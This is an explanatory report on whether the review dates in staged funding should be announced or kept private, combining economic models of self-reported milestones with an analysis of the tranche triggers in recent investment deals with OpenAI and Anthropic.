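# Staged Funding of AI Developers That Report Their Own Milestones: Should the Review Date Be Announced or Kept Private?

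## Staged funding, self-reported milestones and three kinds of private review date

In staged funding, an investor commits a large sum to a project but pays it out in instalments, or tranches, and keeps the right to stop between them. The investor pays each tranche on a set date or when the project meets a condition. The condition is often a milestone, which is an intermediate result, such as a working prototype, that has to come before the finished product. Staging is standard in venture capital. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) cites a sample in which 72.8% of venture capital contracts used it. Some recent commitments to frontier AI labs also pay out in tranches.

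Investors fund projects in stages so that they can stop partway. If a project fails, they lose only the money already paid out rather than the full amount. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, describes venture capitalists who gather information at intervals and drop companies with little chance of going public. In Wolf's account, a prototype serves the same purpose because it is a cheap way to learn about a project before paying for the rest of it.

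The developer runs the project and usually wants the money to keep coming. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, gives two motives for this, neither of which requires bad faith. The developer enjoys having the funds, and every extra month is another chance for the idea to work. The developer therefore has the most to lose if the project stops, but it also knows the most about whether to stop. It sees progress first, because the investor may lack the expertise to judge the work or may not have full access to the lab.

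The review date is the date on which funding ends unless the developer has reached the milestone. The two sides can announce the date by fixing it at the start, so that both know it. The US National Institutes of Health works roughly this way. Li (2026) notes in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* that it requires annual progress reports from the researchers it funds and uses them to decide whether to continue. The date can also stay private, which can mean at least three things.

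### A lab with two stages to finish

Suppose an investor pays a lab $1 million a month to build first a prototype and then a product. The lab hands over the product as soon as it is finished, and the payments end. After a final deadline, T, of 24 months, the product is worth nothing to the investor, perhaps because a competitor will have one on sale by then.

Nobody knows how long either stage will take. Economists usually model this uncertainty with a Poisson process. As long as the lab keeps working, its chance of finishing the current stage in the next short interval is the same no matter how much time it has already spent. That chance per unit of time is the stage rate, λ. If λ is 0.1 per month, each stage takes 1/λ, or ten months, on average, and the two together take twenty.

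So a lab with no prototype after ten months is no closer to one than on the day it started. Real research is not quite like this, because partial progress accumulates and a long run of failures suggests that the idea itself is wrong (Wolf and Li both build models in which people learn about the project's quality as they go). In the simple version, the chance that the lab has finished neither stage by month t is e^(−λt), and the chance that it has a prototype but no product is λt·e^(−λt).

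With λ at 0.1, the lab starts with a 69% chance of delivering the product within 24 months. At month 18, a lab that has its prototype but no product has a 45% chance of finishing in the remaining six months, while a lab without a prototype still has to complete both stages and has a 12% chance. Since neither lab has a product, the investor can't tell which one it is paying $1 million a month to fund.

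### What "private" can mean

The baseline is an announced review date of month 12. Both the funder and the lab know the date, and funding stops if the lab has no prototype by then.

In one private arrangement, the developer tells the investor the odds of each possible review date, say an even chance of month 6 or month 18, then draws the date and keeps it secret. When that month arrives, the developer reports whether it has a prototype, and if it has none, the investor stops paying. Senkov allows for this, with a developer who publicly chooses the odds and privately observes the draw. The developer's promise to report is as firm as it would be with an announced date. The arrangements differ only in how predictable the date is, so the comparison is between one certain date and a lottery over several.

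In another arrangement, the investor draws the date and hides it from the developer. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a contract with a guaranteed period of funding, followed by a probation during which the investor may end the project at random. They note in a footnote that instead of randomizing every day, the investor could "randomly and secretly" draw a single end date in advance. Secrecy then affects the developer's behaviour, because a lab that knows the review is in month 12 may act differently in month 11 from one that could be reviewed in any month. This effect does not arise when the lab holds the date itself.

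Under discretionary reporting, the developer promises no date and reports when it likes. No date is drawn at random, so there are no odds to know. An announced date, by contrast, is a promise, and dropping that promise can have a large effect. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) applies its model to a drug company that wants its regulator to put off a recall. In the paper's two-period example, a company that could bind itself to reveal more in the second period would give the regulator a good reason to wait in the first. Without a binding promise, the regulator expects a company strongly opposed to a recall to test later only as much as it takes to prevent one. The regulator therefore expects to gain nothing from those tests, and the offer of later information no longer gives it a reason to wait. The offer does give it a reason when the two sides want similar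 enough things.

When a developer chooses when to report, the timing of the report also conveys information. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a manager who decides when to release information to the market. It finds that investors read later disclosures more favourably, even though the time at which the manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. A funder can leave the timing to the developer and still commit in advance to its own response. In *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021), an agent privately sees a breakthrough and chooses when to prove it, but the principal has fixed in advance how to respond to each possible timing.

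Results about one of these arrangements do not apply to the others. For example, a proof that a lab should, or should not, randomise its own reporting date does not show whether an investor should review the lab without notice.

### Commitment

Suppose the lab promised to report at month 12, and that month has come without a prototype. An honest report would end the funding, but the lab might get a few more months of it by staying silent. A party has commitment when it must follow the rule it set at the start, even when it would now gain by breaking it.

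The models differ widely in who can commit. Senkov assumes that the developer can, on the grounds that a signed contract fixes the form of reporting and that fabricating evidence carries prohibitive legal costs. The investor in that model cannot commit and can walk away at any time. In Green and Taylor, the investor can commit to every term of the contract, and the developer needs to be given a reason to tell the truth. In Orlov and colleagues, neither side can commit to future actions. When two of these papers seem to disagree about dates, this difference is one of the first things to check.

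A secret date is also harder to enforce than an announced one. If the contract names month 12, anyone can check whether the lab reported then. If a lab secretly drew month 9 and didn't report, it can claim in month 10 that it drew month 18, unless it recorded the draw with a third party beforehand. An investor with a secret date can cheat in the same way, for example by moving the review forward when money is tight.

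### Hidden effort and reports nobody can check

In Senkov's model, stages arrive at rate λ for as long as the investor pays, so the two sides disagree only about when to stop. Green and Taylor add hidden effort. The developer can divert the money, for example to a scientist's unauthorised pet project. During that time the stage rate falls to zero and the developer gets a private benefit. The investor sees only a lack of results, which could also be due to bad luck. A review date then has to limit how long the investor pays for a stalled project and also give the developer a reason to work on the funded project. These two purposes may require different dates.

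Reports also differ in whether the investor can check them. An investor can test a prototype, but may not be able to verify a developer's claim to have solved the hard part. The milestone in Green and Taylor is one the investor can't check. They cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most commonly in estimates and status reports.

A developer can mislead an investor by faking a result or by concealing one, and which it is tempted to do depends on how the investor responds to the news. In Li's model, verifiable evidence rules out faking but not concealment. A scientist who privately gets a promising result is tempted to hide it, because disclosing it would lower their bonuses from then on. Making the result verifiable therefore does not by itself benefit the investor. A lab about to lose its funding is instead tempted to claim a prototype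 it does not have, and in that case a check would help.

When the date is announced and the milestone is checkable, the investor can draw a conclusion from the lab's silence. If the lab could prove that it has a prototype, and must do so in month 12 to keep its funding, then silence in month 12 means there is no prototype, while silence in month 11 means very little. If the lab keeps the date secret or has promised no date, there is no single month in which the investor can conclude from silence that the prototype doesn't exist.

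### Disliking uncertainty about a date

The lab that draws its own date has different prospects under an announced review in month 12 than under a review set by coin toss for month 6 or month 18, even though the average review date is the same.

A review's expected cost to the lab is the probability that it has no prototype on the review date, multiplied by the further funding it would otherwise have received. Without a review, the investor would pay until the product is finished or month 24 arrives, whichever comes first. A lab with no prototype and R months left would therefore receive funding for another (1/λ)·[2 − e^(−λR)·(2 + λR)] months on average.

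| Review date | Chance of no prototype | Further months of funding lost if the investor stops | Expected loss, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 55% | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| Month 12 | 30% | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| Month 18 | 17% | 5.7 | 0.9 |

The lab loses 4.2 months of funding on average under the coin toss (halfway between 7.5 and 0.9), against 3.1 months under the announced date. Moving the review from month 12 to month 6 increases the loss by 4.4 months, while moving it to month 18 reduces the loss by only 2.2. The lab dislikes uncertainty about the date only in the sense that its average result over the possible dates is worse than its result at the average date. In this example, it counts every month of funding equally and would be indifferent to an ordinary fair bet over money.

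A party whose losses curved the other way would prefer the coin toss. The investor has to weigh for itself the payments it saves against the products it gives up. The calculation also assumes that the lab behaves the same whether or not it knows the date. If not knowing makes the lab work harder or report more honestly, that effect could outweigh the loss from the spread.

### Better for whom

Moving an announced review from month 12 to month 18 gives the lab about two more months of funding on average, which the investor pays for. Some of that money lets labs finish products that an earlier review would have cancelled, and the rest goes to labs that were never going to finish in time. Whether the later date is better depends on whether it is judged by the developer's payoff or the investor's. Senkov solves for the reporting terms that are best for the developer, while Green and Taylor solve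 for the contract that is best for the investor, and all three call their result optimal.

Li finds cases in which both the investor and the developer are worse off when the developer's findings are private, because motivating research then costs the investor more and the investor responds by cutting the research short.

Outsiders include the people who would use the product, rival firms and, for an AI system, anyone exposed to it if the lab hurries a safety test or overstates a result to pass a review. They did not sign the contract, and the calculations leave out their gains and losses. In Senkov's model, for instance, total surplus is the investor's payoff plus the developer's. An outsider might want a project stopped when both parties would happily continue it, or might need an accurate account of a milestone when the investor could accept a vague one.

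Anyone setting a review date, or judging a deal that contains one, therefore needs to know who writes the reporting terms, whether the investor can see where the money goes, whether anyone can check the milestone, and which side has to keep its word. Given those facts, is an announced date better than a secret date drawn by the developer, a secret date drawn by the investor, or no promised date, and for whom?

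## What releases the money in frontier AI deals

Anyone judging a staged deal needs to know what triggers the next tranche, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, on what date, and what happens if it has not. For the lab with a review in month 12, the trigger is a finished prototype. The lab reports that the prototype is finished, and the investor can test it. If it is not finished by month 12, the payments end.

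The large AI deals of 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret. The money goes to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the investors also sell these labs chips or rent them computers, so part of the money returns to them as payment. Several deals depend on computing capacity, which the companies measure in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power (a large nuclear plant produces about 1 GW). Others involve, or reportedly involve, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which an AI system matches people across a wide range of tasks.

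| Deal | Trigger | Who decides | Date | If the trigger does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026: $15bn, then $35bn | An undisclosed milestone or a US stock market listing; Amazon may also pay early | OpenAI gives notice; the test is undisclosed | No review before 31 December 2028 | The commitment lapses |
| SoftBank and OpenAI, March 2025: up to $40bn | OpenAI's corporate restructuring | A legal fact that both sides can see | 31 December 2025 | The total could fall to $20bn |
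| SoftBank and Nvidia with OpenAI, February 2026: $30bn each | Three instalments, as reported | No decision needed if only dates matter | Set by instalment | No milestone reported |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025: up to $100bn, letter of intent | Each gigawatt of Nvidia systems in use | Both sides can count the hardware | As capacity arrives | No further investment |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025: up to 160 million AMD shares | AMD chips in use, plus AMD's share price | Both sides, and the stock market | As capacity arrives | The shares do not vest |
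| Google and Anthropic, April 2026: $10bn, then up to $30bn | Unspecified performance targets | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026: $5bn, then up to $20bn | Amazon's delivery of computing capacity | Not given; Anthropic then chooses when to draw | Ends 30 months after a listing or similar event | The money stays unavailable |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, AGI clause | AGI, which reduces Microsoft's rights | OpenAI, then also an expert panel from October 2025 | None | Microsoft keeps its rights |

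### Amazon and OpenAI: the contract

Much of the text of Amazon's agreement with OpenAI is public because Amazon had to file it with the US stock market regulator. Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock on 31 March 2026, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It would owe another $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first.

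Two days before the signing, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the condition would be a public offering or an AGI milestone. The signed contract includes the public offering. Under the letter agreement attached to the filing, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the $35 billion falls due on a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon replaced the definition of that term with asterisks, so nobody outside the deal can confirm the AGI milestone.

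A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doesn't rule out AGI as the Amazon milestone. The technology news site GeekWire quotes Altman telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", and takes this as a sign that the milestone is something else. But Altman ruled out only new deals that end when AGI is reached, and a deal could pay out at that point without ending.

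The redaction hides the milestone from the public, but Amazon and OpenAI both know what it is, so it does not work like the secret dates in the economic models. No published term in any of these deals calls for a date to be drawn at random.

Under the letter, OpenAI has two business days after the event to notify Amazon in writing. Amazon must then buy all the remaining shares five business days after it receives the notice. If OpenAI sends the notice late, Amazon may delay payment by the same number of days, but it still has to pay.

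OpenAI therefore reports the milestone first, and Amazon then has a week to provide the money. The public text includes no step for Amazon to check the claim before that week begins. The redacted definition might include one, for instance by naming an outside assessor or a figure from audited accounts. OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must also sign a certificate at closing, but as published, it covers the company's general representations and promises, not the milestone.

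Sending a false notice would still be dangerous. Either side can ask a Delaware court to enforce the agreement, and the letter's cap on damages does not apply to intentional fraud. Senkov's assumption that fabrication costs too much looks reasonable here if the milestone is precisely defined. The assumption would be much weaker for a milestone as vague as AGI, because a company could announce it early without clearly lying.

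OpenAI must report the milestone once it has occurred. It must also promptly tell Amazon about any "Specified Event", another redacted term, apparently for something that can hold up the payment. No public clause requires OpenAI to say how far away the milestone is. If OpenAI had stayed silent until March 2027, Amazon could have concluded little more than that the milestone had not yet occurred.

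The closest thing to a review date is 31 December 2028, 34 months after signing, when the commitment lapses if Amazon has not invested the full amount. The commitment can end sooner because it depends on a separate collaboration agreement between the companies. As GeekWire points out, that agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know how either side could terminate it.

Under the listing trigger, OpenAI must warn Amazon at least six weeks before it expects to list. Amazon then pays four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publishes its registration statement, whichever is later, so the money could arrive before the shares start trading. OpenAI can choose when to list, but it can't fake a listing, and Amazon would learn of one from public documents even without notice from OpenAI.

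Amazon also had the right to buy any or all of the remaining shares at any time. The price was fixed at about $687.69 a share ($35 billion for 50,895,254 shares), and Amazon would have paid the same effective price after a listing. This right to pay sooner differs from the economic models, in which the investor's valuable right is to stop paying. If OpenAI's shares became worth more than $687.69, Amazon would have a reason to buy them whether or not OpenAI had met any milestone.

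### How the $35 billion was paid

Amazon paid all of it within about five months. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing Amazon's filing of 31 July 2026, reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

The Financial Times reported that neither trigger had occurred, according to 张's Chinese-language summary of the story, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The payment sizes fit that account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, except any it could not legally buy. Amazon instead bought $13.7 billion of shares and then a larger amount, which looks more like an investor using its right to buy early.

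If so, Amazon did not waive the milestone, because the contract required it only for OpenAI to force Amazon to pay. News reports that described $35 billion as "contingent" were right that OpenAI could not demand the money before the milestone was met, but they missed that Amazon could choose to pay anyway.

A dispute with Microsoft, rather than research progress, seems to have held up the money. 张 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their cloud contract in April 2026. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership. Resolving the dispute may have been one of the redacted conditions, or Amazon may have waited until OpenAI was free to work with it.

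Amazon had probably expected to pay early. In its February announcement, Amazon said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", which would be an odd way to describe money that might not be due until the end of 2028. Amazon also finished paying before much of the related business had begun. According to its first-quarter results, OpenAI's use of about 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, would start ramping up in 2027.

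### Amazon and Anthropic: the investor's own milestones

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* described the later money as tied to "commercial milestones" and dependent on performance. A reader would naturally assume that the performance meant was Anthropic's.

The quarterly report that Amazon (2026) filed at the end of April describes a different arrangement. The $20 billion is a facility, meaning a pool of money that Anthropic can draw on. None of it is available at first, and amounts become available as Amazon, rather than Anthropic, reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity".

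Once Amazon has delivered, Anthropic decides whether and when to draw on the facility. In return for the cash, it issues convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), or common stock if it has already listed. The facility expires 30 months after a listing or similar event. The filing gives no end date if no such event occurs.

This arrangement reverses the usual roles in staged funding, because Anthropic waits for Amazon to deliver capacity. Under the published terms, a setback in Anthropic's research would not by itself cut off the funding. Amazon could slow its own funding by delivering capacity late, but that would also delay its revenue from that capacity. Anthropic has pledged to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The Next Web reports that this secures up to 5 GW of capacity, with nearly 1 GW expected by the end of 2026.

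Anthropic's need for cash grows as computers arrive and it has to pay for them, so a facility that opens on delivery supplies money at about the time Anthropic needs it. But this trigger gives Amazon very little of the usual benefit of staging, which is protection against paying for a project that is going badly.

Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports purchases of $10 billion in the second quarter, twice the initial amount announced in April. The extra $5 billion equals the maximum under an option in Amazon's April filing, which allows it to invest in Anthropic's future funding rounds and reduces the facility by the amount invested. If Amazon used the whole option, $15 billion of the facility would remain. That would be consistent with the $18 billion that 张 reports as paid, out of a possible $33 billion, since Amazon had invested $8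 billion by the end of 2025 and has now added $10 billion.

### Google and Anthropic: performance targets

Google's deal with Anthropic, announced the same month, may be closer to textbook staged funding. Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit "performance targets".

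Those two words could describe sales, spending on Google's computers or scores on an AI test. An auditor can check sales, and Google can see how much of its computing capacity Anthropic uses, but a test score may come from the developer's own evaluation. The Amazon facility turned out to depend on Amazon's deliveries, so it would be unwise to guess which of these Google meant, or even to assume that Anthropic is responsible for meeting all the targets.

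A developer's incentive to report a milestone depends on the price at which the next tranche buys shares, as well as on the size of the tranche. The Next Web noted reports that venture capital firms were offering Anthropic money at valuations of $800 billion or more. If Google's $30 billion also buys shares at the $350 billion valuation, those shares would be worth about $69 billion at $800 billion, ignoring dilution. Google would then want Anthropic to hit the targets, and Anthropic might prefer to raise the money elsewhere. If the price moves with the market, neither company has these incentives.

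### SoftBank, Nvidia and AMD

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set the clearest condition of the group. In March 2025 it announced an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion first and the rest around the end of the year. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its corporate restructuring by 31 December 2025. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December.

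All four questions have clear answers for this deal, which comes close to having an announced review date. The milestone was a legal change that anyone could verify, the date was public, and both sides knew what would happen if it was missed. Unlike in the models, missing the date would have halved the investment rather than ended it. The condition also gave SoftBank no information about the quality of OpenAI's models.

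SoftBank and the AI chipmaker Nvidia seem to have dropped conditions of this sort from their 2026 investments in OpenAI. Reuters relayed a pre-signing report that each planned to invest $30 billion in three instalments, and GeekWire's account of the final round confirms the amounts. If the instalments depend only on dates, the investors can spread out their payments but are not entitled to stop them if OpenAI has a bad year.

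Nvidia had previously planned a more conditional investment. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into use. Nvidia can easily verify that a gigawatt is in operation because it supplies the hardware. But this milestone measures construction, and a lab can fill a data centre on schedule while its research stalls. The $30 billion that Nvidia committed in February 2026 was less than a third of the sum in the letter.

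In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's competitor, gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in steps as it puts AMD chips into use, from the first gigawatt to the sixth, and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. Tying the warrants to chip use gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying from AMD. Anyone can look up the share price, and OpenAI can influence it only indirectly.

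### Microsoft's AGI clause

Under the AGI clause in Microsoft's older agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights once OpenAI reached the AGI milestone. Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion in exchange for a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to resell its models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*.

OpenAI's board was originally responsible for deciding when the company had achieved AGI. The developer would therefore have measured the milestone, announced it and gained from it. It would have been tempted to declare AGI early to escape an obligation rather than to bring in a tranche.

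In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. GeekWire reports that Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and allowed OpenAI to develop products jointly with other companies, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 they renegotiated again, and 张 reports that this ended Microsoft's near-exclusive hold on OpenAI's cloud business.

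The panel is the only outside check that the parties to any of these deals have publicly added to a developer's own finding about its models. Its usefulness depends on what the panel can see, which is a problem for any self-run evaluation.

### Five kinds of trigger

Under the reported terms, SoftBank and Nvidia release the $60 billion on calendar dates. The payments don't depend on any measurement, so there is nothing to misreport.

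Nvidia's 2025 plan, AMD's warrants and Amazon's facility for Anthropic all depend on installed computing capacity. In each deal the investor is also the supplier, so it knows what it has shipped. Information problems remain, but in some of them the lab has to check on the investor. For example, Amazon says its cloud agreements with both labs include obligations on the performance of its chips.

Corporate events released SoftBank's money in 2025 and could have released Amazon's $35 billion. The developer has a great deal of control over when it restructures or lists its shares, but almost no room to lie about whether it has done so.

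No published condition in these deals includes a revenue figure, though Google's performance targets and Amazon's redacted milestone might. Revenue would fall between a self-reported milestone and an independently verified one, because the developer keeps the books but an auditor can inspect them.

The models of self-reported progress apply most directly to triggers based on AI capability, but these are the hardest to find. Microsoft's clause is the only confirmed example, and it affects an investor's rights without releasing a tranche. Amazon's $35 billion is a reported but unconfirmed example.

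Under the published terms, no tranche in these deals depends on something only the developer can measure, though Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI and Google's $30 billion for Anthropic might. Together they make up $65 billion of the $85 billion in conditional money in the three deals of February and April 2026. Amazon has already paid its part, apparently without the milestone, so Google's $30 billion is the larger open question.

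Companies also disclose more about the consequences of failure in some deals than in others. Amazon's commitment to OpenAI would have lapsed, and SoftBank's could have shrunk by half. Amazon used a milder penalty in its agreement to buy the satellite company Globalstar, described in the same quarterly report. The price of about $10.9 billion falls by up to $110 million, or about 1%, if Globalstar misses certain operational milestones. A company that could lose 1% has much less reason to slant its reports than one that could lose a whole tranche.

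## Working out how much the developer has to report

Amazon's published contract does not require OpenAI to say how far away its milestone is. A developer might still volunteer this information if the investor would otherwise refuse to fund it. Senkov works out the least a developer has to promise to get funded, and for most projects worth funding, that doesn't include a review date.

### A lab that can keep quiet about a finished product

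In the two-stage lab, c is again $1 million a month and λ is 0.1. Suppose the competitor's product is now due in month 30 instead of month 24, so λT is 3. When the investor stops paying, it collects the product's value, v, if the product is finished, and nothing otherwise. The investor can't restart the funding later.

So far we have assumed that the lab hands over the product as soon as it is finished. In Senkov's model, the investor can't see when either stage is finished, so a lab with a finished product can stay quiet and keep collecting $1 million a month. The investor still gets the product eventually, but it also pays for months after the work is done.

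On day one, the lab commits to a rule for when it will report news. The rule can cover either stage and can have the lab report at once, after a delay or at random. The investor then decides, moment by moment, whether to keep funding the lab. In the basic version, the lab gains a dollar from every dollar of funding and has no share in the product, so it wants the funding to last as long as possible.

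The cost-benefit ratio, κ = c/(vλ), is the average cost of one stage, c/λ, as a share of the product's value, v. A higher κ makes the project less attractive to the investor. Here a stage costs $10 million on average, so κ is 0.2 for a $50 million product and 0.4 for a $25 million product. Since the lab has to finish two stages, a project with κ above one half would lose money on average even if the lab had unlimited time.

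### Why the developer writes the terms

Senkov lets the developer propose the reporting terms because in some markets many investors compete for a few capable teams. The main example is quantum computing, where investors' interest has grown while skilled people remain scarce. The start-up PsiQuantum raised more than $200 million in 2019 while telling potential investors that it hoped to have a commercially viable quantum computer within five years. In an earlier version of the paper, Senkov also says that the developer may understand the technology and how such projects progress better than anyone else.

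An investor could respond by sending in its own expert. Senkov rules this out in the basic model, either because experts are too scarce and costly or because the developer keeps them out, citing the risk of leaks. The blood-testing start-up Theranos gave its investors that reason.

Frontier AI labs only partly fit this description. The reported venture capital offers to Anthropic suggest that it could be selective about its investors, but very few investors can also supply gigawatts of computing capacity.

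### Funding a lab that reports nothing

An investor that hears nothing has to go by the odds. Another short stretch of funding pays off only if the lab already has its prototype and has not yet finished the product. (The chance of finishing both stages within the same short stretch is negligible.) The lab is in that position at time t with probability λt·e^(−λt). Multiplying this by λv gives the investor's expected gain per month, and the funding costs c per month. After dividing both by λv, the investor gains from carrying on whenever

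λt·e^(−λt) > κ.

The left-hand side starts at zero, peaks at 0.368 in month 10 and then falls as the lab becomes more likely to have finished. The investor therefore loses money on average at first, then gains, then loses again. With a $50 million product, the investor gains from about month 3 to month 25 and stops funding then. By that point there is a 72% chance that the product is ready, and the investor's expected profit over the whole project is $10.6 million.

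The investor will start only if the gains in the middle outweigh the early losses. If it stops at time S and s stands for λS, it breaks even when e^(−s)·(1 + s + s²) = 1. The solution is s ≈ 1.793, which gives κ ≈ 0.298 and a product worth $33.5 million. The investor will not fund a silent lab if the product is worth less than that. Moving the final deadline does not change this figure if the investor would stop before the deadline anyway.

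At the other extreme, the product may be so valuable that the investor is still gaining at the final deadline. This happens when κ is at most λT·e^(−λT), which is 0.149 in the example.

### Funding a lab that reports everything

Suppose instead that the lab reports each stage as soon as it finishes. Once the product is ready, the investor stops and collects v. While the lab has a prototype but no product, a month of funding brings an expected gain of λv and costs c, so it is worth paying for whenever κ is below 1. This doesn't depend on how long the lab has had the prototype, so the investor keeps paying until the product is ready or month 30 arrives.

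For a lab without a prototype, the calculation changes over time. A prototype obtained at time t is worth

(v − c/λ)·(1 − e^(−λ(T−t)))

to the investor. The first bracket is the product's value minus the average cost of one stage, and the second is the chance of finishing that stage before the final deadline. As the deadline approaches, the prototype's value shrinks to zero. The investor should stop when λ times this value has fallen to c. Dividing by λv turns that condition into (1 − κ)·(1 − e^(−λ(T−t))) = κ, and solving for t gives the investor's preferred review date:

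t = T + (1/λ)·ln((1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ)).

The logarithm is negative, so the date falls before T. With a $25 million product, the review comes 11 months before the final deadline, in month 19. With a $50 million product, it comes three months before, in month 27. The formula sets how long before the deadline the review comes, so if the competitor's launch slips by six months, the investor's preferred review date should slip by six months too.

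If the formula gives a date before day one, the investor should not start at all. Setting t to zero gives the highest κ at which anyone would fund the project:

κ = (1 − e^(−λT))/(2 − e^(−λT)).

In the example this is 0.487, or a product worth $20.5 million.

According to Senkov, an investor with full power over the reporting terms would get all of this news. With a $50 million product, it would expect to make $22.6 million, more than twice as much as from a silent lab. Nearly all the improvement comes from hearing promptly that the product is finished. Hearing about the prototype adds only about $75,000, because 7% of labs still lack one in month 27, and stopping such a lab saves less than three months of funding.

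### What the developer offers

To find the developer's best terms, it helps to know when news of completion is enough by itself. Suppose the lab reports a finished product at once but never mentions the prototype. The investor then pays for (1/λ)·[2 − e^(−λT)·(2 + λT)] months on average, or 17.5 in the example. It gets the product with probability 1 − e^(−λT)·(1 + λT), or 80%. It breaks even when

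κ = [1 − e^(−λT)·(1 + λT)]/[2 − e^(−λT)·(2 + λT)],

which is 0.457, or a product worth $21.9 million.

Senkov gives formulas for these boundaries. With λT = 3, and κ converted into dollars for a lab that costs $1 million a month, they give the following terms.

| κ | Value of the product | What the lab promises | What the investor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.149 | $67.0m or more | Nothing | Pays until month 30 |
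| 0.149 to 0.457 | $21.9m to $67.0m | News of completion, after a delay | Pays until it hears that the product is finished, or until month 30 |
| 0.457 to 0.487 | $20.5m to $21.9m | Immediate news of completion, and a review date for the prototype | Also stops on the review date if there is no prototype |
| 0.487 and above | $20.5m or less | Nothing | Never starts |

When the product is worth $67 million or more, the lab has no reason to report anything. The investor pays for all 30 months, although the work takes up only 17.5 of them on average.

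For products worth between $21.9 million and $67 million, the lab can stay silent until the latest date that the investor will tolerate. On that date it says whether the product is finished, and if it isn't, the lab reports completion as soon as it happens. With a $50 million product, that date is month 29. The lab then expects to collect $29.4 million, and the investor expects to make $10.6 million, the same as it would have made with no reports.

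An investor would fund a silent lab only if its product were worth at least $33.5 million. A $25 million product falls short of that, so the lab has to report sooner, in month 14. With that promise, the investor expects to break even instead of losing money, which Senkov assumes is enough for them to invest. A real investor would want to expect some profit, so the lab would have to report somewhat earlier.

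The lab promises to report a finished product immediately from month 14 onwards, so silence after that means the product is unfinished. If it reported only in month 14, the investor would think it more and more likely that the lab had since finished, and would be tempted to stop. The chance that an unfinished project has its prototype is λt/(1 + λt), which rises from 59% in month 14 to 71% in month 25. The investor needs only a 40% chance to justify another month, so it keeps funding the lab without ever hearing about the prototype.

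The lab could also keep the investor paying in other ways. For example, when the investor would have funded a silent lab for a while anyway, the lab can report completion after a fixed lag that gets shorter as the project goes on. Senkov suggests that a developer could justify such a delay by saying it needs time to recheck its data.

The date in month 14 is easy to confuse with a review date. In Senkov's quantum computing example, the start-up tells investors when it plans to finish the computer. If it misses that date, nothing happens, and funding continues until the computer is ready or time runs out. An investor who finds such a target in a contract should check whether missing it has any consequence.

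A review date with consequences appears only for products worth between $20.5 million and $21.9 million. If the product is worth $21 million, the investor would still expect to lose about $0.7 million even with prompt news of completion. Adding a review in month 6, the investor's preferred date, changes this to an expected profit of about $0.1 million. The lab therefore has to offer some review, and Senkov finds that the lab does best by announcing a single date at the start, set as late as the investor will accept.

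### Why bad news comes last

Completion is good news about the project, but reporting it ends the lab's income, just as reporting a missing prototype does. The lab prefers to report completion because doing so benefits the investor more for each dollar of funding the lab gives up.

When a lab admits that its product is finished, the investor saves the remaining payments and still gets the product, so the investor gains exactly what the lab loses. When a lab admits that it has no prototype, the investor also saves the remaining payments but gives up the chance that the lab would have finished in time.

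With the $25 million product, for example, a lab without a prototype in month 19 still has a 30% chance of finishing by month 30. That chance is worth $7.5 million to the investor, but funding the lab until then would cost $9.7 million on average. If the investor stops, it comes out $2.2 million ahead and the lab loses $9.7 million of funding. The lab could have given the investor the same $2.2 million by reporting completion earlier, which would have cost the lab only $2.2 million.

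The lab first shares the news it loses less by sharing, which is that the product is complete. As the project becomes less attractive, the lab reports completion sooner, and it starts reporting the prototype only when it already reports completion without delay. It never agrees to a rule that would stop the funding while it has a prototype but no product, because at that point both sides want to continue.

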